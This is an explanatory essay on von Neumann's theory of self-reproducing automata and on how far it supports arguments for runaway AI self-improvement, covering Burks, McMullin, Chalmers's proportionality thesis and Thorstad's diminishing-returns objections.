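# Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines in arguments for runaway self-improving AI

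## How does von Neumann's self-reproducing machine work?

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first stored-program computers. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he explained how a machine could reproduce itself, meaning that it could build, from simpler parts, another machine like itself that could then do the same. He worked this out on paper, as a problem in logic.

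Some writers on artificial intelligence have since taken the theory as support for the prediction that AI will undergo recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system improves itself or its successor, including the ability to make further improvements. They expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's term for the rapid growth in intelligence that should follow once machines design better machines. A proof that machines can reproduce does not obviously support the prediction that they will improve themselves without limit, since a copy need not be an improvement. But von Neumann himself remarked that above a certain size of machine, the building of machines by machines could become "explosive". How far that remark supports the prediction depends on the details of the design, especially where the plan for the offspring comes from.

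### The puzzle about complication

Von Neumann called the machines in his theory automata. An automaton is a machine described only by its parts, their states and the rules by which they act. Some automata build other automata. Von Neumann (1966) noticed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that two opposite statements about these builders both seem obvious.

One argument that machines can only build simpler machines starts from machine tools, which are more complicated than the pieces they make. More generally, an automaton that makes another must contain a full description of its product, as well as rules for carrying out the work. The maker should therefore be more complicated than its product, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

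Living things suggest the opposite. Organisms produce organisms like themselves with no loss of complexity, and over long periods their complexity has even increased. Today's organisms descend from ancestors so much simpler that von Neumann found it inconceivable that the ancestors held any description of their descendants.

"Complication", which decreases in the workshop and increases in nature, was von Neumann's term for how involved an object's purposive operations are, its "potentiality to do things". He admitted that the notion was vague and unscientific, and he never defined it. Explaining how machines copy themselves would solve only half of the puzzle. McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann's real problem was the other half, which was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves in a general and open-ended way.

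### The parts and the tape

Von Neumann reasoned about machines simple enough to describe completely, because nobody understood organisms well enough. He started with about a dozen kinds of elementary parts. Choosing them takes some judgement, because defining parts as large as whole organisms would assume the ability to reproduce that the theory is meant to explain, while using parts as small as atoms would require solving problems in physics first.

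The logician Arthur Burks, who edited the 1966 book after von Neumann's death, reconstructed one version of the parts list from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann discuss it in June 1948. Four of the eight parts handle signals: one sends a pulse if a pulse arrives at either of its two inputs, another only if pulses arrive at both, another if a pulse arrives at the first input but not the second, and the last is a source of pulses. The other four are mechanical: a rigid girder, an organ that welds two parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a "muscle" that shrinks to zero length when a pulse reaches it. The automaton floats among an unlimited supply of these parts, catches the ones that touch it, tests what kind they are and joins them together.

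To do this, the machine needs instructions, which are made of the same parts as everything else. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes a zigzag chain of girders in which each joint holds one binary digit. A joint with a side girder stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. Such a code can describe any automaton that the parts can form. The chain that describes an automaton X is its description tape, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X). At least at first, he preferred a tape that lists the building steps in sequence over one that lists the pieces and how they fit.

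The idea came from Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can imitate any other, given a description of that machine on its tape. Turing's machines produce only marks on a tape, but in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann wanted a machine that produces other machines, and he saw no difficulty in principle with this.

### Constructor, copier and control

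The design has three working units, which von Neumann labelled A, B and C.

A is a universal constructor, a machine that builds any machine of a given class when given its description. Here the class is everything that can be assembled from the listed parts. A takes in φ(X), the description of a machine X, gradually uses it up, and assembles X from the loose parts around A.

B takes in any tape and produces two tapes identical to it. It does not carry out the instructions on the tape. Von Neumann compared B to an office machine that reads one punched tape and punches another.

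C is the control. It switches B and A on in the right order, ties certain things together and cuts them loose.

None of these units breaks the workshop rule by itself. A can build X only if it is given φ(X), and von Neumann granted that φ(X) is, on any reasonable view, as complex as X. B produces two copies of something it has already received, which adds no complication, and C has no creative ability.

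But X can be any automaton, so let X be A + B + C. The machine starts with its own description attached, and the following happens.

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| B copies the tape | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| A builds a new body and uses up one tape | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| C ties the remaining tape to the new body and cuts the pair loose | (A + B + C), and separately (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |

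The offspring in the last row is identical to the parent as it was at the start, but the parent has lost its tape and cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out in a note to the lecture that if B makes three copies instead of two, the process ends with two complete machines. In the 1948 version, A instead builds the offspring first, and B then copies the instructions and inserts the copy into the finished offspring.

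### Why the plan does not have to contain itself

Von Neumann argued that X can be A + B + C without circularity, even though C must handle X and X then includes C. The definitions of A, B and C don't depend on this choice. He specified A and B before mentioning any particular X, and he specified C in terms that hold for every X. One writes out φ(A + B + C) only after completing all three designs.

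Another worry is that the plan can never be complete. If the machine includes its plan, then the plan must describe itself, and so on forever. The computer scientists Moshe Sipper and James Reggia illustrate this with an architect in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2001). To draw a perfect blueprint of her own studio, she has to draw the blueprint lying in the studio, and inside it a smaller blueprint. She avoids this by leaving that spot blank and including a photocopier in the plans. The builders build the studio and the photocopier, copy the blueprint, and put the copy in the empty spot.

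Von Neumann's tape describes the machine's body, including the place where a tape goes, but not the tape itself. The machine uses the tape twice. Part A follows it as instructions, and part B copies its digits without interpreting them.

For his later model, in which machines are patterns on a grid of square cells, von Neumann calculated how much tape a description needs. Suppose the body fits in a rectangle of α by β cells. A full description needs αβ numbers for the states of the cells and six more for the position and size of the rectangle. With punctuation between them, these numbers take up at least 2αβ + 12 cells of tape. A body of 10 by 10 cells has 100 cells and needs a tape of at least 212, so the tape cannot fit inside the rectangle it describes. B solves this problem because it is a copier of fixed size that can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann regarded copying as the essential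 step, the one that breaks the rule that the maker must exceed its product.

Von Neumann's machine works from a tape instead of inspecting itself and copying what it finds. In 1949 his objection to self-inspection was mostly practical. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been copied, whereas a chain has a beginning and an end. About three years later he gave a deeper reason. Inspecting a working machine requires sending signals into it, which may set it going and change it during the copying, while a tape stays as it is. He also thought it very likely that a machine trying to derive its own description by inspection would run into a logical paradox, but he offered no proof.

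Von Neumann himself said in 1948 that the tape does roughly the work of a gene and that the copier duplicates the genetic material. This was five years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA. He cautioned that a real gene probably holds only some general cues, not a complete description of the organism.

### The extra device and its inheritance

So far the machine does nothing except reproduce. Von Neumann next let the tape describe one more device, D, which can be any automaton at all. The rule of operation stays the same:

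(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The parent on the left has no D in its body, only the description of D on its tape. The offspring has both, and from then on every generation has both. (The 1948 lecture uses other letters: there D stands for A + B + C, and the extra device is F.)

With D in place, von Neumann could define a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in the system. Its effect depends on where the change occurs.

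A change to A, B or C in the working body will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. For instance, C might not switch on the copier at the right moment. A change to D in the body may not interfere with reproduction, but the offspring won't inherit it, because its body is built from the description on the tape. Rocha (2025) stresses in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that only changes to the description pass to the offspring.

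If the change falls in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the parent builds an offspring with a faulty constructor, copier or control. Von Neumann expected that offspring to be sterile.

If a change to the tape falls in the part that describes the device D, the parent builds an offspring with a different device, D′, and gives it a copy of the altered tape. The constructor, copier and control are intact, so the offspring can reproduce, and its own offspring carry D′ too. This is an inheritable mutation. Von Neumann wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include the ability to undergo such mutations, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

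Von Neumann's verdict of sterility was slightly too strong, and "usually sterile" is safer. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp accept that changes to the constructor's description will typically be fatal but argue that some need not be. They tested this in Tierra, a computer world of small reproducing programs. Their ancestor program built its offspring by translating a coded description with a lookup table, and the description included the table. Some descendants had altered tables but still produced offspring like themselves. When they gave the original ancestor one such descendant's description, the ancestor could not build that descendant, which showed that the translation had changed.

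The copier copies whatever is on the tape, so nothing in the scheme favours a better D′ over a worse one. Von Neumann thought a random change would most probably be lethal.

### A count of parts

This example uses invented numbers to show how a machine can build something larger than itself. Suppose A + B + C has 1,000 parts, D has 100, and describing one part takes ten parts' worth of tape. The parent's body is A + B + C alone, but its tape describes all 1,100 parts of A + B + C + D, so the tape has 11,000 parts.

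The parent has 12,000 parts, 1,000 in its body and 11,000 in its tape. It builds an offspring with a body of 1,100 parts and gives it a copy of the tape, for a total of 12,100. The workshop rule therefore fails, because the offspring is larger than the parent, both in body and in total, and can do whatever D does, which the parent could not.

But the design of the extra 100 parts was on the parent's tape before the process began. Von Neumann made the same point in 1948, when he told his audience not to worry about how a fixed constructor can build something larger and more complex than itself. A larger product needs more instructions, he said, and somebody has to supply them. The offspring reads a tape that describes 1,100 parts and builds a body of 1,100 parts, as does every later generation, so the only growth is the first increase of 100 parts.

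The machine can build a body of 1,200 parts only if its tape describes all 1,200. Either a designer writes the extra parts into the description, or a change to the tape happens to add them. In the second case, the larger machine is better only if the added parts do something useful. The machine will build any parts added to the tape and pass on their description, but it has no unit that works out what to add.

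### The two models and the texts

Von Neumann developed this scheme in two models. In the kinematic model, girders and muscles float in a reservoir. The cellular model, which he took up after a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, replaces the reservoir with an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states and changes by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine in this model is a pattern of cells. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that it builds by extending an arm into blank cells and turning those at the tip into working ones. The grid allowed an exact treatment, which had been difficult with floating parts, but it also made the machine very large. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, cite an estimate of about 200,000 cells for one machine with its tape, and note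 that nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until the 1990s.

Both models leave out most of the practical problems that would trouble an engineer. Von Neumann set fuel and energy aside, though he thought he might add a battery to the list of parts later. The parts come ready-made and in unlimited supply. Moore (1956) pictured the machine in a well-stocked storeroom, where it and its offspring could continue only as long as the stock lasted. The design also has no means of repair, although when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked in 1948 about computers that could repair themselves after damage, von Neumann replied that one could certainly design such machines and that only the poor state of materials stood in the way.

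Von Neumann gave the first public lecture on the theory at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, and it appeared in print in 1951. He gave five more lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and from late 1952 he worked for about a year on a manuscript about the cellular model but did not finish it. Burks edited the Illinois lectures and completed the manuscript's design, and the two were published together in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death. The recording of the lectures had by then disappeared, and the typescript had gaps and missing words, so Burks reconstructed parts of the text using notes from attendees. Von Neumann's remark that synthesis can become "explosive" comes from these lectures.

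## What did von Neumann establish about machines that build more complicated machines?

Later writers who quote von Neumann on machines that build better machines mostly draw on two short passages. One is at the end of his 1948 Hixon Symposium lecture, and the other is in the last of his 1949 Illinois lectures, just before he describes the parts of his machine.

### The threshold in 1948

After presenting the design in his 1948 lecture, von Neumann called his results "very crude steps" towards a systematic theory of automata. From them he tentatively concluded that complication is "probably degenerative" on its lower levels, meaning that a machine there can build only machines less complicated than itself. At a certain minimum level, it becomes possible for an automaton to reproduce itself "or even construct higher entities". This minimum is the complexity threshold, for which he gave no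 figure in the lecture.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is enough to show that some machine can build its equal. Proving that no machine below a certain size can do so would require ruling out every small machine, however cleverly designed, and von Neumann did not attempt this. He had only the workshop argument, and his own design had just shown a way around it, so he was right to qualify the claim with "probably." In a footnote to the printed lecture, he asked readers to take the whole piece only as a general outline of ideas and tendencies.

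### The "explosive" passage

In his Illinois lectures, von Neumann went further. He argued that self-reproducing machines are possible on paper, so a machine can build another without any loss of complication, and can even build one more complicated than itself. He concluded that only machines below some minimum level of complication must produce simpler ones. Nobody knew how to measure complication, but he thought that something like this would hold even by "the crudest possible standard", a count of parts. He guessed that the minimum would be "in the millions" for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He had no good estimate, but expected that somebody would work one out before long, with a lot of labour. For comparison, he assumed about 5,000 vacuum tubes when he discussed computers in the same lectures.

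In the remark that later writers quote, von Neumann said there is a critical size below which the building of automata is degenerative and above which it, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". By "explosive" he meant that each automaton can produce others that are more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself".

In his next paragraph von Neumann said that all of this stays in "the realm of vague statement" until someone defines complication correctly. He did not think anyone could define it yet. Physicists had to discuss simple mechanical and thermodynamic systems for a long time before they found the right concepts of energy and entropy, and he expected the same for complication. He hoped that examples such as the self-reproducing machine, which he went on to describe, would lead to a definition.

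Von Neumann explained "explosive" in terms of the step from one generation of machines to the next. He did not say how fast the steps would happen or that they would get larger. Although few people would call it an explosion, a line of machines in which each generation is more complex than the last by one useful part, forever, would fit his explanation.

The condition "if properly arranged" matters too, because size alone is not enough. Burks, in his commentary on von Neumann's manuscript, describes a universal constructor that holds its own description but doesn't copy it. With the invented numbers used earlier, this machine has 11,000 parts, 1,000 in its body and 10,000 in its tape. It builds only a 1,000-part body with no tape, which can build nothing further. If it also copies the tape, it produces a machine equal to itself, or a larger one if the tape describes an extra device.

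The exact wording of the "explosive" passage is uncertain, so it would be unwise to base much on a single word. Burks put his own additions to the lectures in square brackets, and this passage is outside them, but he warned that much of the text outside the brackets is also "heavily edited". The meaning is probably von Neumann's, because the typescript was worst where he was writing formulas on the blackboard, and this passage has none. In the 1948 lecture, which von Neumann published himself, he wrote that complication above the threshold "can become self-supporting and even increasing".

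### Complication as the ability to do things

By "complication", von Neumann meant the ability to do things, and he used the number of parts as a crude substitute for it. The "higher potentialities" of the offspring are therefore abilities, not just greater size. This is a good argument for reading these passages as a forecast of ever more capable machines.

Taylor and Dorin go further in *From Idea to Reality*, arguing that von Neumann saw self-reproduction and evolution as a means of producing complex automata that could solve real scientific and engineering problems. The page they cite lists his research questions but mentions no practical use. Burks's introduction to the 1966 book gives them some support. He reports that von Neumann wanted ever more powerful computers and saw the lack of a theory of complicated automata as a practical barrier to building them. But Burks also says he does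 not know what led von Neumann to the problem of self-reproduction.

But a definition in terms of abilities makes the claim harder to establish, because saying that an offspring has higher potentialities requires saying at what, whereas parts can be counted without knowing what a machine is for. In the lecture before the "explosive" passage, von Neumann insisted that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, or fast or slow, without naming the milieu in which it operates. He said engineers knew roughly how to design a computer for the typical problems of mathematical analysis but had very little idea how to design a good one for translation. An offspring could be better than its parent in one setting and worse in another, and the theory provides no way to rank the two overall.

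Von Neumann also thought that engineers might be close to the limit of how complicated they could make artificial machines "without really fundamental insights into a theory of information", though he added that such statements can sound ridiculous five years later. In 1949 he was looking to a better theory to make more complicated machines possible, and he did not suggest that machines would supply that theory.

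### Five questions

In the manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann replaced the general talk of complication with five questions, labelled (A) to (E).

| Question | What it asks | The answer he expected to give |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Logical universality | Can a single automaton carry out every logical operation that finite means allow? | Yes, as Turing had already shown |
| (B) Constructibility | Can one automaton build another from suitable raw materials, and which ones can it build? | Yes |
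| (C) Construction-universality | Can a single automaton build every other automaton? | Yes |
| (D) Self-reproduction | Can an automaton build others exactly like it, and perform further tasks as well? | Yes |
| (E) Evolution | Can building progress from simpler to increasingly complicated automata, and from less efficient to more efficient ones? | Yes "to some extent", once someone states the question more clearly |

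Question (E) is the one that matters for self-improvement. Von Neumann wrote that a positive answer would have limited relevance until someone formulated the question less ambiguously, and in particular defined "efficiency". As in 1949, he had no agreed sense of "better" with which to answer whether machines would produce better machines.

He returned to (E) for less than a page at the end of the chapter and made two suggestions. One was that a machine could contain logical devices that alter its own description tape in response to stimuli, which would change what it passes on to its offspring. He saw no difficulty in including such devices and called this "a step in the right direction", but he thought it would take much more analysis to become really relevant. This is the closest the manuscript comes to a machine that improves its successor by design, though he did not say how the devices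 would distinguish good alterations from bad ones.

His other suggestion was natural selection. Machines that reproduce in the same space will eventually collide, and biologists regard conflict between organisms as an important mechanism of evolution. Von Neumann thought the conditions under which this could work in his models might be complicated but deserved study.

According to Burks, von Neumann never returned to the topic. The cellular model was also poorly suited to studying it, because the model is deterministic. No tape in it ever changes by chance, so a mutation has to come from outside or from a collision. Burks says that von Neumann hoped eventually to study self-reproduction and evolution in a probabilistic cellular system, but did not live to develop one.

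Even for questions (B) to (D), von Neumann promised only existence theorems. He would show that certain machines are possible by designing them, but he said he could not prove his designs optimal or his assumptions minimal. Such a design sets only an upper limit on the threshold. For instance, the estimate of about 200,000 cells for his machine means that self-reproduction is possible at that size in that grid, but a smaller machine might also be able to reproduce itself. Burks found a simpler way to read and write the tape while completing the design, so von Neumann's version was certainly not the smallest.

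### McMullin's graph of machines

McMullin argued in 2000 that von Neumann's real problem was the growth of complexity. If he was right, the design does establish something important about (E), because it shows that there are paths from simpler machines to more complicated ones.

The argument is easiest to follow on a graph where each point is a possible machine, complete with its tape, and an arrow runs from machine X to machine Y whenever X can build Y. If the workshop rule held everywhere, every arrow would lead from a more complicated machine to a less complicated one. A machine that reproduces itself has an arrow that loops back to itself. If these loops were the only arrows, machines could copy themselves but never build anything more complicated. Growth in complexity requires chains of arrows that lead to more complicated machines, and for open-ended growth there must be no upper limit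 on the complexity these chains reach.

In von Neumann's design, the chains come from changes to the tape. M(D) is the complete machine with an extra device D. Normally M(D) builds another M(D), but after an inheritable mutation it builds M(D′) instead. There is therefore also an arrow from M(D) to M(D′), if accidents to the tape count as part of the building.

Suppose the code for D is 0000 and the code for a much more capable device is 1011. Three single-digit changes lead from the first to the second, through 1000 and 1010. The devices described by 1000 and 1010 may be useless, but the machines carrying them can still reproduce, because all four machines have the same constructor, copier and control, and the extra device plays no part in reproduction. The intermediate codes only have to describe something that the constructor can build and that doesn't interfere with reproduction. Longer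 codes need a longer chain, and the tape may have to grow, but the reasoning is the same. Since D can be any automaton in the class, there is no limit to how complicated it can be.

The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar point about biology in 1979, in a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote in *From Idea to Reality*. Dyson wrote that as organisms become more complex, evolution only has to modify and extend the genetic instructions, not redesign the basic biochemical machinery.

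Some points on the graph have no arrow leading to them. Burks gives as an example one cell in a short-lived state that normally occurs only during construction, surrounded by eight cells in a certain resting state. This pattern can exist only in the first few moments of the grid's history, so no machine can build it. The universal constructor builds only machines that stay at rest until a signal starts them. Burks did not think this a serious restriction, because such machines can still carry out any computation.

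Von Neumann's own headings support McMullin's view of his aim. Burks chose the title *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann's outline for the Illinois lectures is titled "Theory and Organization of Complicated Automata", and the heading of the last lecture ends with "Problems of Hierarchy and Evolution". He also insisted that self-reproduction must include inheritable mutation, which would be an odd requirement for someone interested only in copying. However, almost all of the manuscript is about designing the organs needed for (C) and (D). Most likely, he cared most about growth and found that he could make copying precise first.

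### Possible growth and actual growth

A path on the graph does not mean any machine will follow it, and McMullin was clear that von Neumann had shown only that growth was possible. Suppose the code for D has 1,000 binary digits and differs from the code for some better device in 100 of them. A random change to one digit has a one in ten chance of bringing the code closer to the better one, and otherwise takes it further away. If random changes continue, the code drifts until it differs from the better one in about half of its digits. Something has to keep the good changes and discard the bad ones, and the design contains nothing that does this.

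McMullin also pointed out that von Neumann's machines are too fragile to evolve in practice, and von Neumann's manuscript supports this. Von Neumann required the region around a reproducing machine to be at rest and free of other active machines. If a machine tried to build a second offspring where it had already built one, the finished offspring would probably interfere with the work, causing "an unforeseeable class of malfunctions". To prevent such collisions between relatives, he devised arithmetical rules that give every descendant its own place on the grid. These rules can't protect a machine from unrelated ones, and it can't easily move out of their way, because moving a structure across the grid is about as complex as reproducing it. Competition between machines, which should drive selection, would therefore tend to destroy them.

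Chance failures would also be a problem for any physical version. Von Neumann considered a computer with 5,000 tubes, each operating 100,000 times a second, in which a single failure ruins the whole. He estimated that it would run for about seven hours between errors only if a tube failed no more than once in ten trillion operations, and he said that tubes were not that reliable. A machine with a million such parts, at the low end of his guess for the threshold, would need parts 200 times more reliable. Organisms avoid this problem because they can keep working despite errors and repair or bypass the damage. Von Neumann separately studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, but he never combined that work with the self-reproducing design.

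McMullin also argues that growth in complexity does not strictly require self-reproduction. X could build a more complicated Y, and Y a more complicated Z, without any of them copying itself. On the graph, this is an uphill chain with no loops. Self-reproduction is useful because it leaves many machines at each level, so one failure doesn't end the line. But an argument for self-improving machines does not need von Neumann's proof that machines can copy themselves, and that proof alone does not show that a machine can build a more complicated one.

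### The problem of trivial self-reproduction

Burks instead treated self-reproduction as the main result, and then had to explain why it is an achievement. In 1969 he called the result "obviously substantial" but said that one must state it in a way that "cannot be trivialized". He imagined a grid in which every cell is either off or on, and a cell turns on when any of its neighbours is on. If a single cell counts as an automaton, then a cell that is on trivially reproduces itself in the cells next to it. Burks proposed to exclude such cases by requiring the self-reproducing automaton to also be a Turing machine. Von Neumann's design can meet this requirement, because one can combine the universal constructor with a universal computer and let the combination reproduce.

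In 1973 the computer scientist Gabor Herman showed that, with suitable rules for the grid, even a universal computer and constructor can reproduce itself in a trivial way. He concluded that the existence of such a machine is not in itself relevant to how organisms or machines reproduce, and that theorists would need conditions other than universality to exclude the trivial cases.

McMullin's reading removes most of this difficulty. Burks's cell can only produce another cell that is on. It has a loop on the graph but no arrow to anything more complicated, so it doesn't solve von Neumann's problem and can be excluded without an extra requirement. McMullin's reading seems the better account of what von Neumann achieved, and it fits von Neumann's own reason for excluding crystals.

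However, the trivial cases count against any fixed figure for the threshold. In Burks's grid, an automaton with only one part can build its equal, because the rules of the grid carry out the reproduction. Von Neumann said that the minimum number of parts depends on how one defines them. His guess of "millions" was for one kind of parts list, and it does not carry over to programs or computers, whose parts are quite different.

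### What von Neumann proved, argued and left open

- **Proved:** In the 29-state grid there is a universal constructor for machines that start at rest, and it can reproduce itself. Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, dates the proof to the early 1950s, but von Neumann's unfinished manuscript from that time contains errors, some of which called for considerable redesign. Burks corrected them, and James Thatcher worked out a complete design. Pesavento and R. Nobili first ran the machine in 1994, with extra rules added to simplify it.
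- **Argued informally:** Below some minimum size, machines can build only simpler ones. The minimum is in the millions for simple parts. Above it, a properly arranged line of machines can keep producing more capable ones.
- **Left open:** What complication and efficiency mean, what would select the better machines, whether any line of machines would in fact keep improving, and how fast.

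## What must be added to reach runaway self-improvement?

An argument that starts from von Neumann's machine and ends with machines that improve themselves without limit has to establish six claims.

| Claim | Support in von Neumann's work |
|---|---|
| (1) A machine can copy itself. | Yes. He designed one, and others completed the design. |
| (2) Copies can vary and pass the variation on. | Yes. Offspring inherit changes to the description tape. |
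| (3) A machine can build a more complicated one. | Yes, if its tape describes the more complicated machine. |
| (4) Successors do better at a chosen task. | Only as a possibility. The extra device D could be useful, but nothing in the design favours useful devices. |
| (5) Successors also do better at designing successors. | No. The machine follows designs and does not produce them. |
| (6) Each round's gain is large enough to sustain or speed up the next. | No. He said nothing about the size of the gains. |

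One example is enough to prove any of the first three claims, because they are only about what machines can do. The other three are about what happens over successive generations, so no single design could prove them. Von Neumann's "explosive" remark does not prove them either, because it too is only about what can happen.

Strictly, the argument could even do without claim (1), since a machine can build a better successor without ever copying itself.

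### Why no claim follows from the one before

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, whether or not the copies improve. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin distinguish replicators that only copy themselves from "evo-replicators", which can also evolve, and "maker-replicators", which can also manufacture other things. A growing crystal is at most the first kind, because it repeats its pattern but has no description that could be altered and then copied with the alteration.

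Bacteria inherit changes, but the changes need not make them more complicated. Some bacteria that live inside insects have become simpler as they evolved, losing most of their genes because the insect supplies what those genes used to provide.

A machine can also build something larger that is no more useful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, describing 100 extra parts on the tape gave the offspring a body of 1,100 parts instead of 1,000. If the extra parts are girders welded into a lump, the offspring can do nothing its parent could not, so it is more complicated by a count of parts but not in von Neumann's sense.

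A chess program may play better than every earlier one and still be unable to write code. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that better performance on general tasks may not improve the particular research activities that are bottlenecks in AI development, and that more research may not yield better systems.

Even machines that help design better successors may not set off an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. That loop has run for decades without one. They argue that AI research could turn out differently, because AI systems may take over a growing share of the work from people.

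### Copying and improving in numbers

Suppose a machine scores 100 on a test, and in each round every machine makes one copy of itself. After ten rounds there are 1,024 machines, and each still scores 100.

Now suppose there is only one machine at a time, and in each round it builds a better successor and shuts down. The first successor scores 10 points more than the original. The table shows the total gain if each later gain is half, equal to, or 1.5 times the one before it.

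| Round | Number of machines, if they copy | Total gain, if gains halve | Total gain, if gains stay equal | Total gain, if gains grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 | 50 | 131.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.98 | 100 | 1,133 |

If each gain is half the previous one, the total gain approaches 20 points but never exceeds it. Every successor is still better than the machine that built it, and each builds a better machine than its own builder did. The first five claims can therefore all be true of a line of machines that never exceeds 120 points. If each gain is instead one and a half times the previous one, the total grows without bound, and ever faster.

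Growth without bound can still be too slow to count as an explosion. If the gains are 10, then 10/2, then 10/3 and so on, the total has no limit, but it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100.

The length of each round also matters. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines machines that each take two years, by their own clock, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two years, the next takes one and the next takes six months, so infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process before then. If the gains in intelligence halved each round, intelligence would approach a limit, and the shorter rounds would only bring the machines close to it sooner. If the first round took one year and each later round took twice as long as the one before, ten rounds would take 1,023 years,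 even if every round brought the same gain.

Human reproduction shows the same difference between copying and improving. It reliably produces new human minds, but Chalmers notes that people have no obvious way to improve the process so that it produces more intelligent children.

### What the existence proof settles

Those who expect an intelligence explosion can cite von Neumann's design as a counterexample to the objection that no machine can build a machine better than itself. If the extra device D is a calculator, a parent that cannot calculate builds offspring that can.

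D can be any automaton that the constructor can build, including one that designs other machines, if such an automaton exists. So nothing in the logic of construction prevents a machine from building a better designer than itself.

A critic can still make the narrower objection that no machine can work out the design of a machine better than itself. Von Neumann's proof does not answer this, because someone had already put the calculator's design on the tape. The history of life is better evidence. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who do have forethought, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. He also counts evolution as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. This is a good reason to doubt that there is any general barrier to designing something better than the designer. But it doesn't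 show how large the steps are, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to make them.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers makes this further requirement for an intelligence explosion explicit in his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". The thesis combines the last two claims, that more intelligent machines are better designers and that they are better by enough to keep the process going.

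Suppose that human intelligence measures 100 and that people can build a machine that measures 110, which makes it 1.1 times as intelligent as its designers. According to the thesis, the best machine it can design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best that people can design, so it measures at least 121. The next measures at least 133.1, and after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human intelligence.

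He also gives a version that does not require a general notion of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that increases in proportion with the ability to create systems that have it. If other abilities that people care about, such as doing science, increase with programming ability, they will explode too.

Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase, then a 2.5% increase, and so on. With those numbers, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

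The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In a second paper titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied that his argument requires each increase to be at least a fixed size, which rules out such a series. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would meet the requirement. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue and acknowledged that he had no conclusive argument.

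In the same paper he reports a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at everything, including training teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would probably bring diminishing returns. Defenders can answer that machines are not restricted to one kind of brain. But the parody has the same form as the argument about machines, so that form alone cannot make the argument convincing.

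Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing. He says that Turing was better at design than an average person by a relatively small margin, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains will continue. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, which counts against linking intelligence so closely to design ability. Both replies are sound. An explosion needs a long series of proportionate or larger gains, and the example shows only that one such gain can happen.

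### The objection from diminishing returns

Thorstad argues more broadly that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each of the rest takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that machines will face this difficulty too, because it comes from the problem and not from the researcher.

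Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. He invites defenders to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

One candidate measure now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this length has doubled every four to seven months for the leading models on a set of software and research tasks.

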